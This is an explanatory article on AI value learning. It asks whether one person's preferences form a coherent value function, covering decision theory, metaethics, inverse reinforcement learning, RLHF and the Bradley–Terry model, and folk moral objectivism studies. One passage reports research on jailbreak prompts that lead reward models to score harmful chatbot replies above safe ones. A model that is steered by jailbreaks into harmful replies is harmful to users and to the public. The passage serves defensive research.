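# Whether one person has a single coherent value function for an AI to learn

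## What it means for a person to have a single value function

Value learning is the task of inferring what a person values from choices, ratings or statements, so that an AI system can act on it. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably follow the values of one or more people. In the simplest case, an AI system acts for only one person. It divides her donations among charities, decides which of her letters deserve a frank answer and which a tactful one, and advises her doctors if she can no longer speak for herself. The system's designer has a record of her moral judgments and has to decide what the system should learn from them.

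A value function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Decision theorists call it a utility function, and machine learning researchers call it a reward function, though they commonly attach the numbers to single steps and add them up over time. An AI system that has the function can look for the action that scores highest. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference matching" for the view that an AI system is aligned with a person when it satisfies her preferences as far as possible. They reject this view, but they find that most approaches to alignment rest on it or on similar views.

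All of this presupposes that she has a value function to learn. Decision theorists have worked out precisely when that is so.

### When preferences fit a value function

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines a person as preferring A to B when she takes A to be more desirable or choiceworthy than B. She is indifferent when she judges each to be at least as good as the other, which differs from having no judgment about how they compare. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about when preferences can be represented by numbers. It covers preferences over outcomes and over lotteries, which are gambles that yield outcomes with known probabilities. Preferences that meet the theorem's four conditions are coherent, meaning that a single value function can represent them.

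Completeness requires that, for any options A and B, a person holds that A is at least as good as B, that B is at least as good as A, or both. Someone who cannot say whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty violates this condition. Whether anybody can violate it depends on what a preference is. Many economists identify preferences with choice behaviour. On that view completeness always holds, because a person who has to choose will choose something. Most philosophers take a preference to be the judgment behind the choice, and a person can pick an option without judging it better. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that those who collect preference data for AI generally don't allow the answer "I cannot compare these", so the data come out complete whatever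 the person thinks. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) adds that such data cannot reveal a person's values where she has no preference.

Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. A buyer violates it if he prefers car B to car A for its speed, car C to car B for its safety, and car A to car C for its looks. The best-known argument against such preferences is the money pump. If the buyer starts with A, he will willingly swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A. He ends up with his original car and less money, and the cycle could repeat. Larry Temkin has argued that transitivity can nonetheless fail when different features matter in different comparisons. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of what "better" means.

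Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them is small enough to accept. If A is the worst of three outcomes, B the middle one and C the best, then some gamble between A and C is as good to the person as getting B for certain. Someone who says that no chance of death, however tiny, is worth taking for ten dollars violates continuity, though the same person would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. An absolute moral prohibition can violate it too. If killing an innocent person is worse than any quantity of other losses, then no chance of doing so is small enough to accept, and very many acts carry some chance of it.

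Independence requires that mixing the same thing into both sides leaves the verdict alone. If she likes tea at least as much as coffee, she should like a coin toss between tea and nothing at least as much as a coin toss between coffee and nothing. That seems hard to deny until one looks at a case of the kind Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s, in which the prize depends on which of a hundred tickets comes up:

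| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Gamble 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Gamble 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Suppose she prefers gamble 2 to gamble 1 because she doesn't want to risk ending up with nothing, and gamble 3 to gamble 4 because she runs that risk either way. Within each pair, the last column is the same for both gambles, so under independence it should not affect her choice. Without that column, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3 and gamble 2 to gamble 4, so she has ranked the same two options in opposite ways. No value function u fits both choices, because the first requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller.

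If her preferences over lotteries meet all four conditions, and only then, there is a function u on outcomes such that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility:

EU = p₁ × u(O₁) + p₂ × u(O₂) + …

Here O₁, O₂, … are the possible outcomes and p₁, p₂, … are their probabilities. Abram Demski, writing on the Alignment Forum, describes the rule as "best-average-case decision making". The function is unique except for its unit and zero point, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for temperature. Say she prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a value of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 0.75. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4. Both sets of numbers lead to the same choices.

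With finitely many outcomes, completeness and transitivity alone guarantee only that a person can rank them, and any numbers in the right order will represent that ranking. But an AI system seldom knows for certain what its actions will bring about, and it cannot sensibly average numbers that record only an order. For example, an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, which beats the 2.5 average for an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. Renumbering the best outcome from 5 to 10 preserves the order but raises the second average to 5, so the second option now ranks higher.

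The theorem shows only that her preferences are as if she carried numbers in her head, and those numbers leave out her reasons. The result also depends on how the designer describes the outcomes. If the designer describes the $0 in gamble 1 as "nothing, plus regret at having passed up a certain $2,400", the two choices in Allais's case no longer conflict. Similar redescriptions can make almost any set of choices coherent, which would make the test useless. A designer who wants to know whether a person is coherent therefore has to decide beforehand which differences between outcomes may count.

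### Whether moral claims can be true

Coherence concerns how a person's rankings fit together. A person with coherent rankings could hold any of several philosophical positions on what a moral claim is. These positions belong to metaethics, the study of the status of moral judgments.

Take the sentence "Abortion is wrong". According to objectivism it is true or false whatever any person or culture thinks of it, so if one speaker affirms it and another denies it, one of them is mistaken. Relativists hold that it is true only relative to some set of standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) mostly discusses the standards of groups: the sentence may be true relative to one society and false relative to another, and both speakers may be right. When the standards belong to an individual, the view is usually called subjectivism, and the sentence is then true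 for a speaker whose own attitudes condemn abortion. Non-cognitivists deny that the sentence is true or false in any substantial sense. A person who utters it, in the summary given by *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, typically expresses an attitude closer to desire or disapproval than to belief. The two speakers then clash as people with opposed wishes clash. (Error theorists agree that there are no moral facts but think that moral claims try to state them, and are therefore false.)

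These positions give a designer different standards for scoring a system. A moral question has a ground truth, meaning a single correct answer, only if objectivism holds for that question. If relativism holds, an answer can be correct relative to a named standard. If non-cognitivism holds, a system can be scored only on how accurately it reports the person's attitude. One person may also be objectivist about some moral issues and relativist, or otherwise non-objectivist, about others, which is called metaethical pluralism.

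Relativism makes it easy to confuse variation within a person with variation between people. It is a view about differing standards, but one person can hold it on her own, even about standards she has never encountered. Whether societies disagree deeply about morality is a separate, empirical question. An objectivist can accept that they do and conclude that many of them are wrong.

Disagreement between people is distinct from conflict within one person. Two neighbours may each have coherent preferences but want opposite things, and the people of a village may agree on everything while each is torn in the same way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore treat alignment with one person and alignment with many as separate problems. The theorem does not help to combine different people's preferences, because the unit and zero point of each person's utility scale are arbitrary. Two travellers may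 rank Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam in the same order and accept the same gambles, even though one sees the options as ranging from living hell to a dream come true and the other from bad to quite bad.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Somebody who doubts that a person has a single value function may have any of these in mind:

- (a) she is objectivist about some moral issues and relativist about others;
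- (b) she has several basic values, none of which reduces to another;
- (c) her preferences break the coherence conditions.

Only claim (c) means that the function doesn't exist. Claim (a) concerns whether she thinks a given question has a ground truth, and claim (b), which philosophers call value pluralism, concerns what she cares about.

Writers on alignment do not always distinguish these claims. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, argue that optimising for preferences commits one to the belief that values are "monist", meaning that there is ultimately only one. They also describe pluralism as recognising that values are relative to cultures, which combines (b) with relativism and with differences between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), however, states that value pluralism does not entail relativism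 and is independent of any metaethical view. *The Specification Trap* (2025) starts from Isaiah Berlin's claim that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, and concludes that no consistent utility function can completely represent human values. That conclusion requires a stronger premise than (b), namely that there are options a person cannot rank at all. A person may have several values, even values without a common unit, and still rank every option.

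None of the three claims entails another, because a person could fit any one of them without fitting either of the other two.

Nora is objectivist about theft and relativist about abortion, but she ultimately cares only about how well lives go. Theft makes lives go worse, and she thinks it is wrong whatever anybody believes. She thinks only a community's standards settle whether a foetus is among those whose lives count. She follows her own community's standards on this, ranks outcomes by the total well-being of everyone who counts, and ranks gambles by the expected total. She therefore meets all four conditions for having a single value function. If she instead applied each country's standards, the same act could count as bad in one country and harmless in another. The designer would then have to include the country in the description of the outcome, but one function would still be enough.

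Suppose Paul has two basic values, longer lives and literacy, and cares about each for its own sake. He trades them at a fixed rate, counting a year of life as worth two people taught to read, however much of either there already is. His value function is 2 × years + readers. If he is offered a choice between ten extra years for certain, worth 20, and an even chance of fifty new readers, worth 25 on average, he takes the gamble. He believes that every moral question has one right answer, including what the exchange rate should be. He may later regret giving up the ten years. Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker have taken regret after a correct choice as a sign that values are plural. Paul's regret may be such a sign, but it doesn't show that his values are incoherent, because he would make the same choice again.

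James Griffin argued that people can have a single scale for ranking without a single value underneath it. On his view, a fixed rate doesn't turn Paul's two values into one. Critics suspect that the scale Griffin proposed, "worth to one's life", is itself a master value. The designer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the formula is the same either way and Paul's choices could not reveal who is right. Engineers already build functions of this form. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that learn a reward function for each value and then maximise a combination of them.

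Edith cares only about pleasure and is as thoroughgoing an objectivist as Paul. She compares two plans for a care home where sixty hours of enjoyment are at stake. Plan A keeps twenty hours for certain. Plan B has a one-in-three chance of keeping all sixty and otherwise keeps none. She strictly prefers A when the plans are described in hours kept. She strictly prefers B when they are described in hours lost, with forty lost for certain under A and a two-in-three chance of losing all sixty under B. Psychologists call this a framing effect. Either preference would be unremarkable alone, but together they rank A above B and B above A, so by transitivity A would have to be better than itself. No value function can give plan A both a higher and a lower expected value than plan B. The designer could make Edith formally consistent by counting "twenty hours kept" and "forty hours lost" as different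 outcomes, but the function would then assign value to the wording, which Edith doesn't value.

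## Learning a value function from one person's choices

A person whose preferences meet the four conditions has a value function, but she cannot state it, so a designer has to reconstruct it from what she does or says. Between 2000 and 2017, researchers developed three ways of doing this, all based on the assumption that she has a single value function.

### Three methods

The oldest method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function and a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) reversed the problem. Its program observes what someone does in a series of situations and looks for a reward function under which those actions were the best available. Ng and Russell assumed that the behaviour was optimal, but even then many reward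 functions usually fit. One that gives every outcome zero always fits, because no other action would have scored higher. Ng and Russell therefore favoured functions under which the observed behaviour scores much higher than the alternatives. Later researchers mostly replaced the assumption of optimal behaviour with "noisy rationality", which assumes that people make mistakes at random, but serious ones less often than minor ones.

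Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that making coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor way to teach it to make coffee. They proposed a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game, in which the human and the robot both receive the human's reward but only the human knows what it is. In one of their examples, the human first makes two items, each either a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ.

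Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Left to herself, she would make two paperclips. If the robot interprets this as ordinary optimal behaviour, it learns only that θ is above one half, so it estimates θ as 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.04 less, but a robot that interprets her choice as a signal will make 50 of each, worth 50 to her. In an assistance game, the robot therefore treats her actions partly as messages. It assigns a probability to each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as she acts.

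In this game, only the robot is uncertain about θ. By definition, θ is fixed at the start and the human observes it, so the game can't represent someone who hasn't made up her mind about paperclips. Later work has allowed more possible reward functions but kept this assumption. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), a human and an assistant build things together in a world like that of the video game Minecraft, and they share one of about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward functions.

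The third method asks a person to compare. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train programs on tasks that people can recognise but not demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, typically within three to five seconds. A neural network, the reward model, learned to score the clips so as to predict these choices, while the robot learned to earn high scores. About an hour of feedback was enough for the backflip. To connect scores with choices, Christiano and colleagues used a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

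P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two options. If the scores are equal, each option has a one-half probability of being chosen. If they differ by 2, the higher-scoring option has a probability of about 88%. Chess ratings similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one will beat the other.

The contractors could also answer that two clips were equally good, or that they could not compare them. Christiano and colleagues counted "equally good" as half a choice for each clip. They excluded pairs marked as incomparable from the data, so the reward model was not trained on the one answer that could have revealed incomplete preferences.

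### What engineers use in 2026

Of the three methods, learning from comparisons has had by far the most influence on chatbots, where engineers call it reinforcement learning from human feedback. It is now one of several training stages. Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the *RLHF Book*, places it after training on examples of instructions and answers, and beside a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. The book says models mostly learn style from preferences. For tasks without checkable answers, *JudgmentBench* (2026) names comparisons and rubrics (written lists of criteria for a good answer) as the two dominant sources of feedback.

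Much of the methodology has changed too. Direct preference optimisation trains a chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats it as the head of a large family of methods. Where engineers do train reward models, *CDRRM* (2026) reports a shift from models that output only a score to models that write a critique first. But newer methods often still use the older statistics. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), for example, describes each response by how it fares on a rubric, then fits an extension of Bradley and Terry's formula to rankings of the responses.

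Hardly any of this work concerns one person. Companies pool the answers of many raters, and the *RLHF Book* reports that many newer teams use feedback from other AI systems instead. A designer can still apply the formula to one person's answers alone.

### Seven choices out of ten

Suppose a designer asks a person ten questions about dividing money or help. Each question offers two answers, A, which treats everyone alike, and B, which favours the people closest to the person answering. Seven questions are about public policy, such as where a city should put its new clinic. Three are about family, such as whose debts to pay first. The designer records only that the person chose A seven times.

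The best-fitting scores make the observed choices most probable, which happens when the formula gives A a probability of 0.7. Then exp(r_A − r_B) equals 7/3, so the gap between the scores is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Only this gap affects the predictions, so scores of 0.85 and 0 predict the same choices as 10.85 and 10.

At least three different people could be behind this record.

Hanna thinks that everyone should count equally, at home as much as in politics. She answered in a hurry and misread three of the questions. She would want the AI to choose A every time, including the three times she chose B.

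Viktor made no mistakes. He always picks A on public policy and B on family matters, because he thinks officials must be impartial but brothers need not be. He would want the AI to do the same. An AI that maximises the fitted score will choose A everywhere, so it will choose against his wishes on every family matter.

Leila could not decide on any of the questions, so she clicked whichever option was on the left, which happened to be A seven times. She has no judgment for the AI to act on. She might want it to lay out the considerations and leave the decision to her, or to ask somebody else.

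If the designer records the topic of each question, Viktor's pattern becomes clear. Hanna could have produced the same pattern by accident, but three random slips in ten questions would fall on exactly the three family questions only once in 120 times. Asking the same questions again would also help distinguish them, since Hanna's slips should then fall on different questions. If the designer shuffles the sides, Leila's choices will drift towards an even split, and the formula will assign her a gap of zero, as if she were indifferent. The designer can find out that she is undecided only by letting her say so and recording the answer.

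The gap of 0.85 also depends on how often the designer assumes people choose by mistake. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a contractor answered at random, since people sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is easy. With that assumption, the same seven choices out of ten give a gap of about 0.96.

Nor is the gap a measure of how much the person cares. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the distances between values come from the gambles a person would accept. In Bradley and Terry's formula, they come from how reliably she picks one option over the other. Someone who always takes eleven dollars over ten, and takes one job offer over another seven times out of ten, gets a far larger gap for the dollar than for the job. (Strictly, perfect reliability calls for an infinite gap, so engineers add a penalty that keeps the numbers finite.)

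With three or more options, the formula makes a prediction that could fail. If she picks A over B seven times in ten, and B over C seven times in ten, the gaps between the scores add up, and the formula predicts that she will pick A over C about 84% of the time. The formula cannot fit a person whose preferences run in a circle, like the car buyer's. If he picks B over A, C over B and A over C seven times in ten each, the best fit gives all three cars the same score, as if he didn't mind which one he got. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the formula's known limits, and adds that the formula reduces every quality of an answer to one number. A designer can detect the failure by comparing the predicted choices with the actual ones, pair by pair, but not by looking at the scores alone.

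### Telling values from errors

Even if the designer records the topics and finds Viktor's pattern, there are two ways to read it. Viktor may value loyalty within a family, or he may value impartiality everywhere, as Hanna does, but affection biases his judgment when relatives are involved. Both readings predict the same choices in these ten questions and any others of the kind, but they call for different behaviour from the AI.

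Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They split a person into two parts: a reward function, which represents what she values, and a "planner", which turns values into behaviour and contains all her skill, bias and carelessness. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same behaviour no matter what the reward is. This result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so observing more behaviour cannot help.

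The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Scientists do this all the time with theories that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward function. By that standard, three absurd explanations do extremely well:

- she values nothing, and her behaviour is just a fixed habit;
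- she values doing exactly what she does at each moment, and is perfectly rational;
- she values not doing what she does at each moment, and is perfectly irrational.

These three explanations are so short because they contain little beyond the information needed to reproduce her behaviour, which any correct explanation must contain. A sensible explanation must also include which of her choices were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed what people were willing to pay for goods. An explanation that treats this effect as a bias must also include its size and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

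Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible explanation from its opposite. Viktor's behaviour is the same whether he values loyalty and pursues it competently, or hates loyalty but is so perverse that he always promotes it. The program for the second explanation needs only one more instruction.

The argument about simplicity is less rigorous than the theorem about planners. Program length depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that sensible explanations are longer and give informal arguments for this, but the mirror image doesn't depend on that conjecture.

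*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the result, points out that if two physical theories make identical predictions, we can use either. An AI that acts for Viktor cannot use just any value function that predicts his choices, because it has to promote loyalty, ignore it or fight it.

Yet people judge one another's values and mistakes every day, and often agree. When a man locks himself out of his house, his neighbours assume he made a mistake, not that he wanted to be locked out. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to show that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational. Their main reply to their own result is that engineers could build some of these assumptions into an AI. Owain Evans and colleagues have done this on a small scale. They assumed that people may have particular biases, such as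 giving too much weight to the near future, and then inferred the strength of the bias together with the preferences. Other researchers start with a noisily rational planner and let it adapt to systematic mistakes.

So value learning can work if the designer supplies something that the choices do not contain. In Viktor's case, that would be a view about whether affection distorts or informs moral judgment. Asking Viktor is surely better than guessing, but his answer may not be stable either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. They also cite a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on choices like those in Allais's case. People disagreed about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

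### Hidden context

Viktor's topics, Leila's left-hand side and Hanna's hurry each affected the answers but were missing from the record. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such factors "hidden context". When a company pools many people's answers without recording who gave them, the rater's identity is hidden context too. The mathematics is the same whether the variation is within a person or between people.

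Their main theorem shows that when there is hidden context, the Bradley–Terry method, given unlimited comparisons of randomly drawn pairs, ranks the options by their Borda count. Borda count is a voting rule in which each voter ranks all the candidates and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. In the theorem, an option's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other options. A reward model fitted to one person is therefore a little like an election among that person's contexts. Viktor chose A on seven questions and B on three, so A won. If the designer had asked three policy questions and seven family ones, the gap would have been −0.85 and the AI would have favoured relatives everywhere, including in city planning, even though Viktor himself was no different.

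Votes of this kind don't show how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and slightly prefer not to read about grants for poor students, but a minority badly needs to know about them. The majority's preference wins most of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out.

Something similar can happen within one person. On eight days in ten, say, a woman wants her assistant to hold her brother's messages until the evening, and the quiet is worth 1 to her. On the other two days he is ill, and hearing from him at once is worth 20. On average, passing the messages on immediately is better for her by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. But if the designer doesn't record whether the brother is ill, her comparisons favour holding the messages by four to one, and the fitted gap is ln 4,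 or about 1.39, in favour of holding.

More data would not solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when there is hidden context, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover even the order of the options' average values. But if the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. Hanna's slips are roughly this kind of noise, so the method ranks her options correctly.

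Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of values for each option instead of a single number. One version learns an average and a spread, and the spread is wider the more a person's rating of the option varies with context. They tested the idea on a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot replies. Raters had been instructed to pick the more helpful reply in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half, but the reward model could not see which instruction applied. In the version with averages and spreads, the visible text explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone. For the mixture it explained 53%, and this drop indicated that the model was missing relevant information.

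They then looked at jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. A distributional model that scored each reply by the very bottom of its distribution did so for 13%. On harmless prompts, the distributional model picked the more helpful reply 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

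The method has limits for a designer with one person's answers. Ten choices between the same two options cannot reveal a spread, because a small gap with narrow spreads and a large gap with wide ones can both predict that she picks one option 70% of the time. The designer would need her comparisons among many options. Even then, a wide spread is a sign that something is missing, but it doesn't identify what. It could come from Viktor, who has a firm view on each topic, or from Leila, who has none. In pooled data, it could also come from several people who are each perfectly steady but disagree with one another.

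### Datasets that label acts right or wrong

Some researchers have collected moral judgments from many people instead of studying one person's. ETHICS, a dataset that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, includes short everyday scenarios labeled by whether the narrator did something clearly wrong. Delphi, a system that Liwei Jiang and colleagues released in 2021, was trained on about 1.7 million moral judgments to judge acts that users typed in. Anyone who measures how ethical a system is by how often it matches such labels treats each label as moral ground truth.

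LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* that no benchmark can measure how ethical a system is. A benchmark consists of a dataset and a metric, and the metric needs correct answers. According to LaCroix and Luccioni, researchers who write moral answer keys assume that objective moral facts exist and that the key records them, and they are seldom justified in assuming this.

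Their other complaint is about using moral dilemmas as test questions. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people. In the first case, a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the second, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. A utilitarian would act in both cases, and a Kantian would at least refuse to push the man. Most people say they would divert the trolley but not push the man. Philosophers devised the cases to bring out such conflicts between theories and intuitions, so an engineer who marks one of the answers as correct has already taken a side in the dispute.

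An engineer needs to know which answers are right, so knowing only that right answers may exist doesn't help. *Against Coercion* (2026) points out that they may exist for lists of values, even though experts in ethics disagree about those lists.

The labels can also be defended as a record of consensus. ETHICS covers acts that are clearly wrong by ordinary standards and leaves out scenarios on which the labellers disagreed. Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi as a model of people's moral judgments, not as an authority on morality. On this reading, a high score means that a system predicts what most people in a certain population would say. That is worth measuring, and it requires no view on whether morality is objective. LaCroix and Luccioni could accept much of this defence. They recommend that researchers talk about values instead of ethics, because this naturally raises the question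 of whose values they are.

This defence is weak for a designer who works for one person, because the consensus comes from other people. It may be a sensible first guess about her values, since most people do think that theft is wrong, but where she disagrees with it, the label is wrong about her. By dropping disputed scenarios, the dataset's builders also remove many of the questions on which she is likely to be torn. If they keep a scenario on which seven of ten labellers chose A, the entry looks exactly like Viktor's record, even though it describes ten people who may each be quite certain.

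### Are preferences values?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to preference matching because they think even accurately measured preferences don't adequately represent what a person values. On their view, a person forms preferences by applying her values to the options in front of her, and those preferences carry over badly to other situations. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, collects some familiar reasons for thinking preferences are inadequate: people may have preferences because they are misinformed, they may have scaled down their wishes to fit what they can get, and what they do often differs from what they claim to want. For example, a man who always orders the cheapest dish may love good food but be short of money. An AI that learned this preference would keep ordering the cheapest dish for him even after he inherited a fortune.

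To measure how common the practice is, Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment. They found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values and 79% never explained what they meant by values. The first figure is probably too high for the field as a whole, because the sample consists of papers that cite at least one of four well-known works, all about learning from human feedback or closely related methods. Still, these are among the most cited papers in the field.

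*Against Coercion* goes further and objects that standard training involves no principled moral criteria. Some critics want richer data. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which record a value together with what justifies it. According to Li, without such a justification an AI could not tell whether a value was the product of addiction or manipulation. In Viktor's case, the record might contain "brothers owe each other more than strangers do" next to his choice of B. The designer could then predict what he would want for a cousin or an old friend. The sentence would also count against the theory that affection had merely clouded his judgment, though people can be wrong about their own reasons.

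Engineers can reply to most of this that they never called a reward model a theory of the person. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, says the Bradley–Terry model is useful because it gives a simple training objective, and "not because it captures every source of preference variation". It calls a reward model a proxy and warns against reading it as an absolute measurement. On this view, a reward model should be judged by whether the system trained with it behaves well. Training on scores that describe nobody in particular can make a chatbot clearer and more polite, and the success of such chatbots suggests that reward models work for this purpose.

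The reply is fair as long as people check the system's behaviour and can correct it. It is weaker when the decision rests on the score because nobody can object. If a hospital's AI ranks treatments for an unconscious patient by a score fitted to her past choices, the doctors are relying on that score as an account of what she values, so it matters a great deal whether she was more like Hanna, Viktor or Leila.

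## Asking people whether a moral question has one right answer

Nora, who is objectivist about theft and relativist about abortion, is invented, and philosophers have mostly assumed that real people are unlike her. According to Wright and Sarkissian's *Folk Meta-Ethical Commitments*, writers who agree on little else have assumed that ordinary people are objectivists about morality as a whole. J. L. Mackie based his error theory, which holds that moral claims are false, on this assumption. Pölzler and Wright's *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism* (2019) finds the evidence for such assumptions surprisingly weak, since it was often introspection or what a philosopher had noticed in the classroom.

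Some early experiments seemed to prove the philosophers right. *Revisiting Folk Moral Realism* (Pölzler, 2016) reviews one in which Wainryb and colleagues told children about two others who disagreed over whether it is okay to hit and kick. All of the five- and seven-year-olds and 94% of the nine-year-olds answered that only one of the two could be right. But a study about hitting cannot show whether the same child would answer differently about another moral issue, so researchers have to ask each person about several.

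### Two ways of asking

In *The psychology of meta-ethics*, one of the most influential studies in the field, Goodwin and Darley (2008) examined whether people think a moral question has one right answer. They used two indirect questions because participants could have understood a direct one, about whether they were objectivists, in too many ways.

For the first, the participant reads a statement, such as that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad, and then answers the question "How would you regard the previous statement?" The options are "true statement", "false statement" and "an opinion or attitude". Goodwin and Darley counted "true" and "false" as objectivist answers and "opinion" as a non-objectivist one.

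The other is the disagreement task, which asks whether two people who disagree on a moral claim can both be right. The experimenter reminds the participant of her view and tells her that someone else in the study sharply disagrees. The participant then says what she would privately conclude: that the other person is "surely mistaken", that possibly neither is mistaken, that she may be mistaken herself, or something else. Answering that either person is mistaken counts as objectivist, though hardly anyone said she might be mistaken herself.

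Together, the two answers give a score from 1 to 3. A student scores 3 if she says it is true that cheating is wrong and thinks that anyone who disagrees is surely mistaken. She scores 1 if she calls it an opinion and thinks that neither side need be mistaken. Mixed answers score 2. Someone who says "true" but allows that neither side need be mistaken may be a subjectivist. Someone who says "opinion" but insists that the other person is mistaken is harder to understand, and Goodwin and Darley suspected that such people were wavering or confused.

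### Robbery, charity and abortion

In the first experiment, 50 Princeton undergraduates read 26 statements. Eight were ethical, five were factual ("Boston is further north than Los Angeles"), five concerned social conventions, such as not wearing pyjamas to a seminar, and eight concerned taste, such as whether Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton. The students rated their agreement with each from 1 to 6 and then gave its status.

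In a second experiment, 76 students, five of them from a theological seminary, read nearly the same statements but answered a different question about status: whether there can be "a correct answer" as to whether the statement is true. Goodwin and Darley thought that participants were less likely to mistake this for a question about how confident they were. The table shows the results for the ethical statements that students tended to accept:

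| Statement | Mean agreement, out of 6 (first experiment) | Called it true (first experiment) | Said there can be a correct answer (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening fire on a crowded street is bad | 5.79 | 68% | not asked |
| Robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is bad | 5.77 | 61% | 83% |
| Cheating on a lifeguard exam is wrong | 5.72 | 58% | 83% |
| Racial discrimination is wrong | 5.86 | 54% | 79% |
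| Anonymous donation to charity is good | 5.42 | 36% | 51% |
| Helping a terminally ill friend to die is permissible | 4.36 | 8% | 17% |
| Stem-cell research on embryos is permissible | 4.58 | 2% | 24% |
| Early abortion is permissible | 4.12 | 2% | 22% |

Students agreed most with the statement about racial discrimination, but more of them called the statement about bank robbery true. Only 6% called the abortion statement false and 92% called it an opinion, so opposition to abortion doesn't explain why so few called it true.

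The students also didn't use "true" simply to mean "I strongly agree". They agreed slightly more with the statement that Bill Clinton was a better public speaker than George W. Bush (5.52) than with the one about charity (5.42). Yet only 12% called the statement about Clinton true, a third of the figure for charity.

At least half of the students must have given the statements about cheating and abortion a different status. For cheating, 58% chose "true", while for abortion only 8% chose either "true" or "false". Even if all of that 8% also chose "true" for cheating, another 50% chose "true" for cheating but neither "true" nor "false" for abortion. If each student had treated all moral claims alike, the group could still have been divided, but the split would have been the same for every statement. For example, if 58% had thought every moral claim was true or false and the other 42% had thought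 every one was an opinion, the figure would have been 58% for all the ethical statements.

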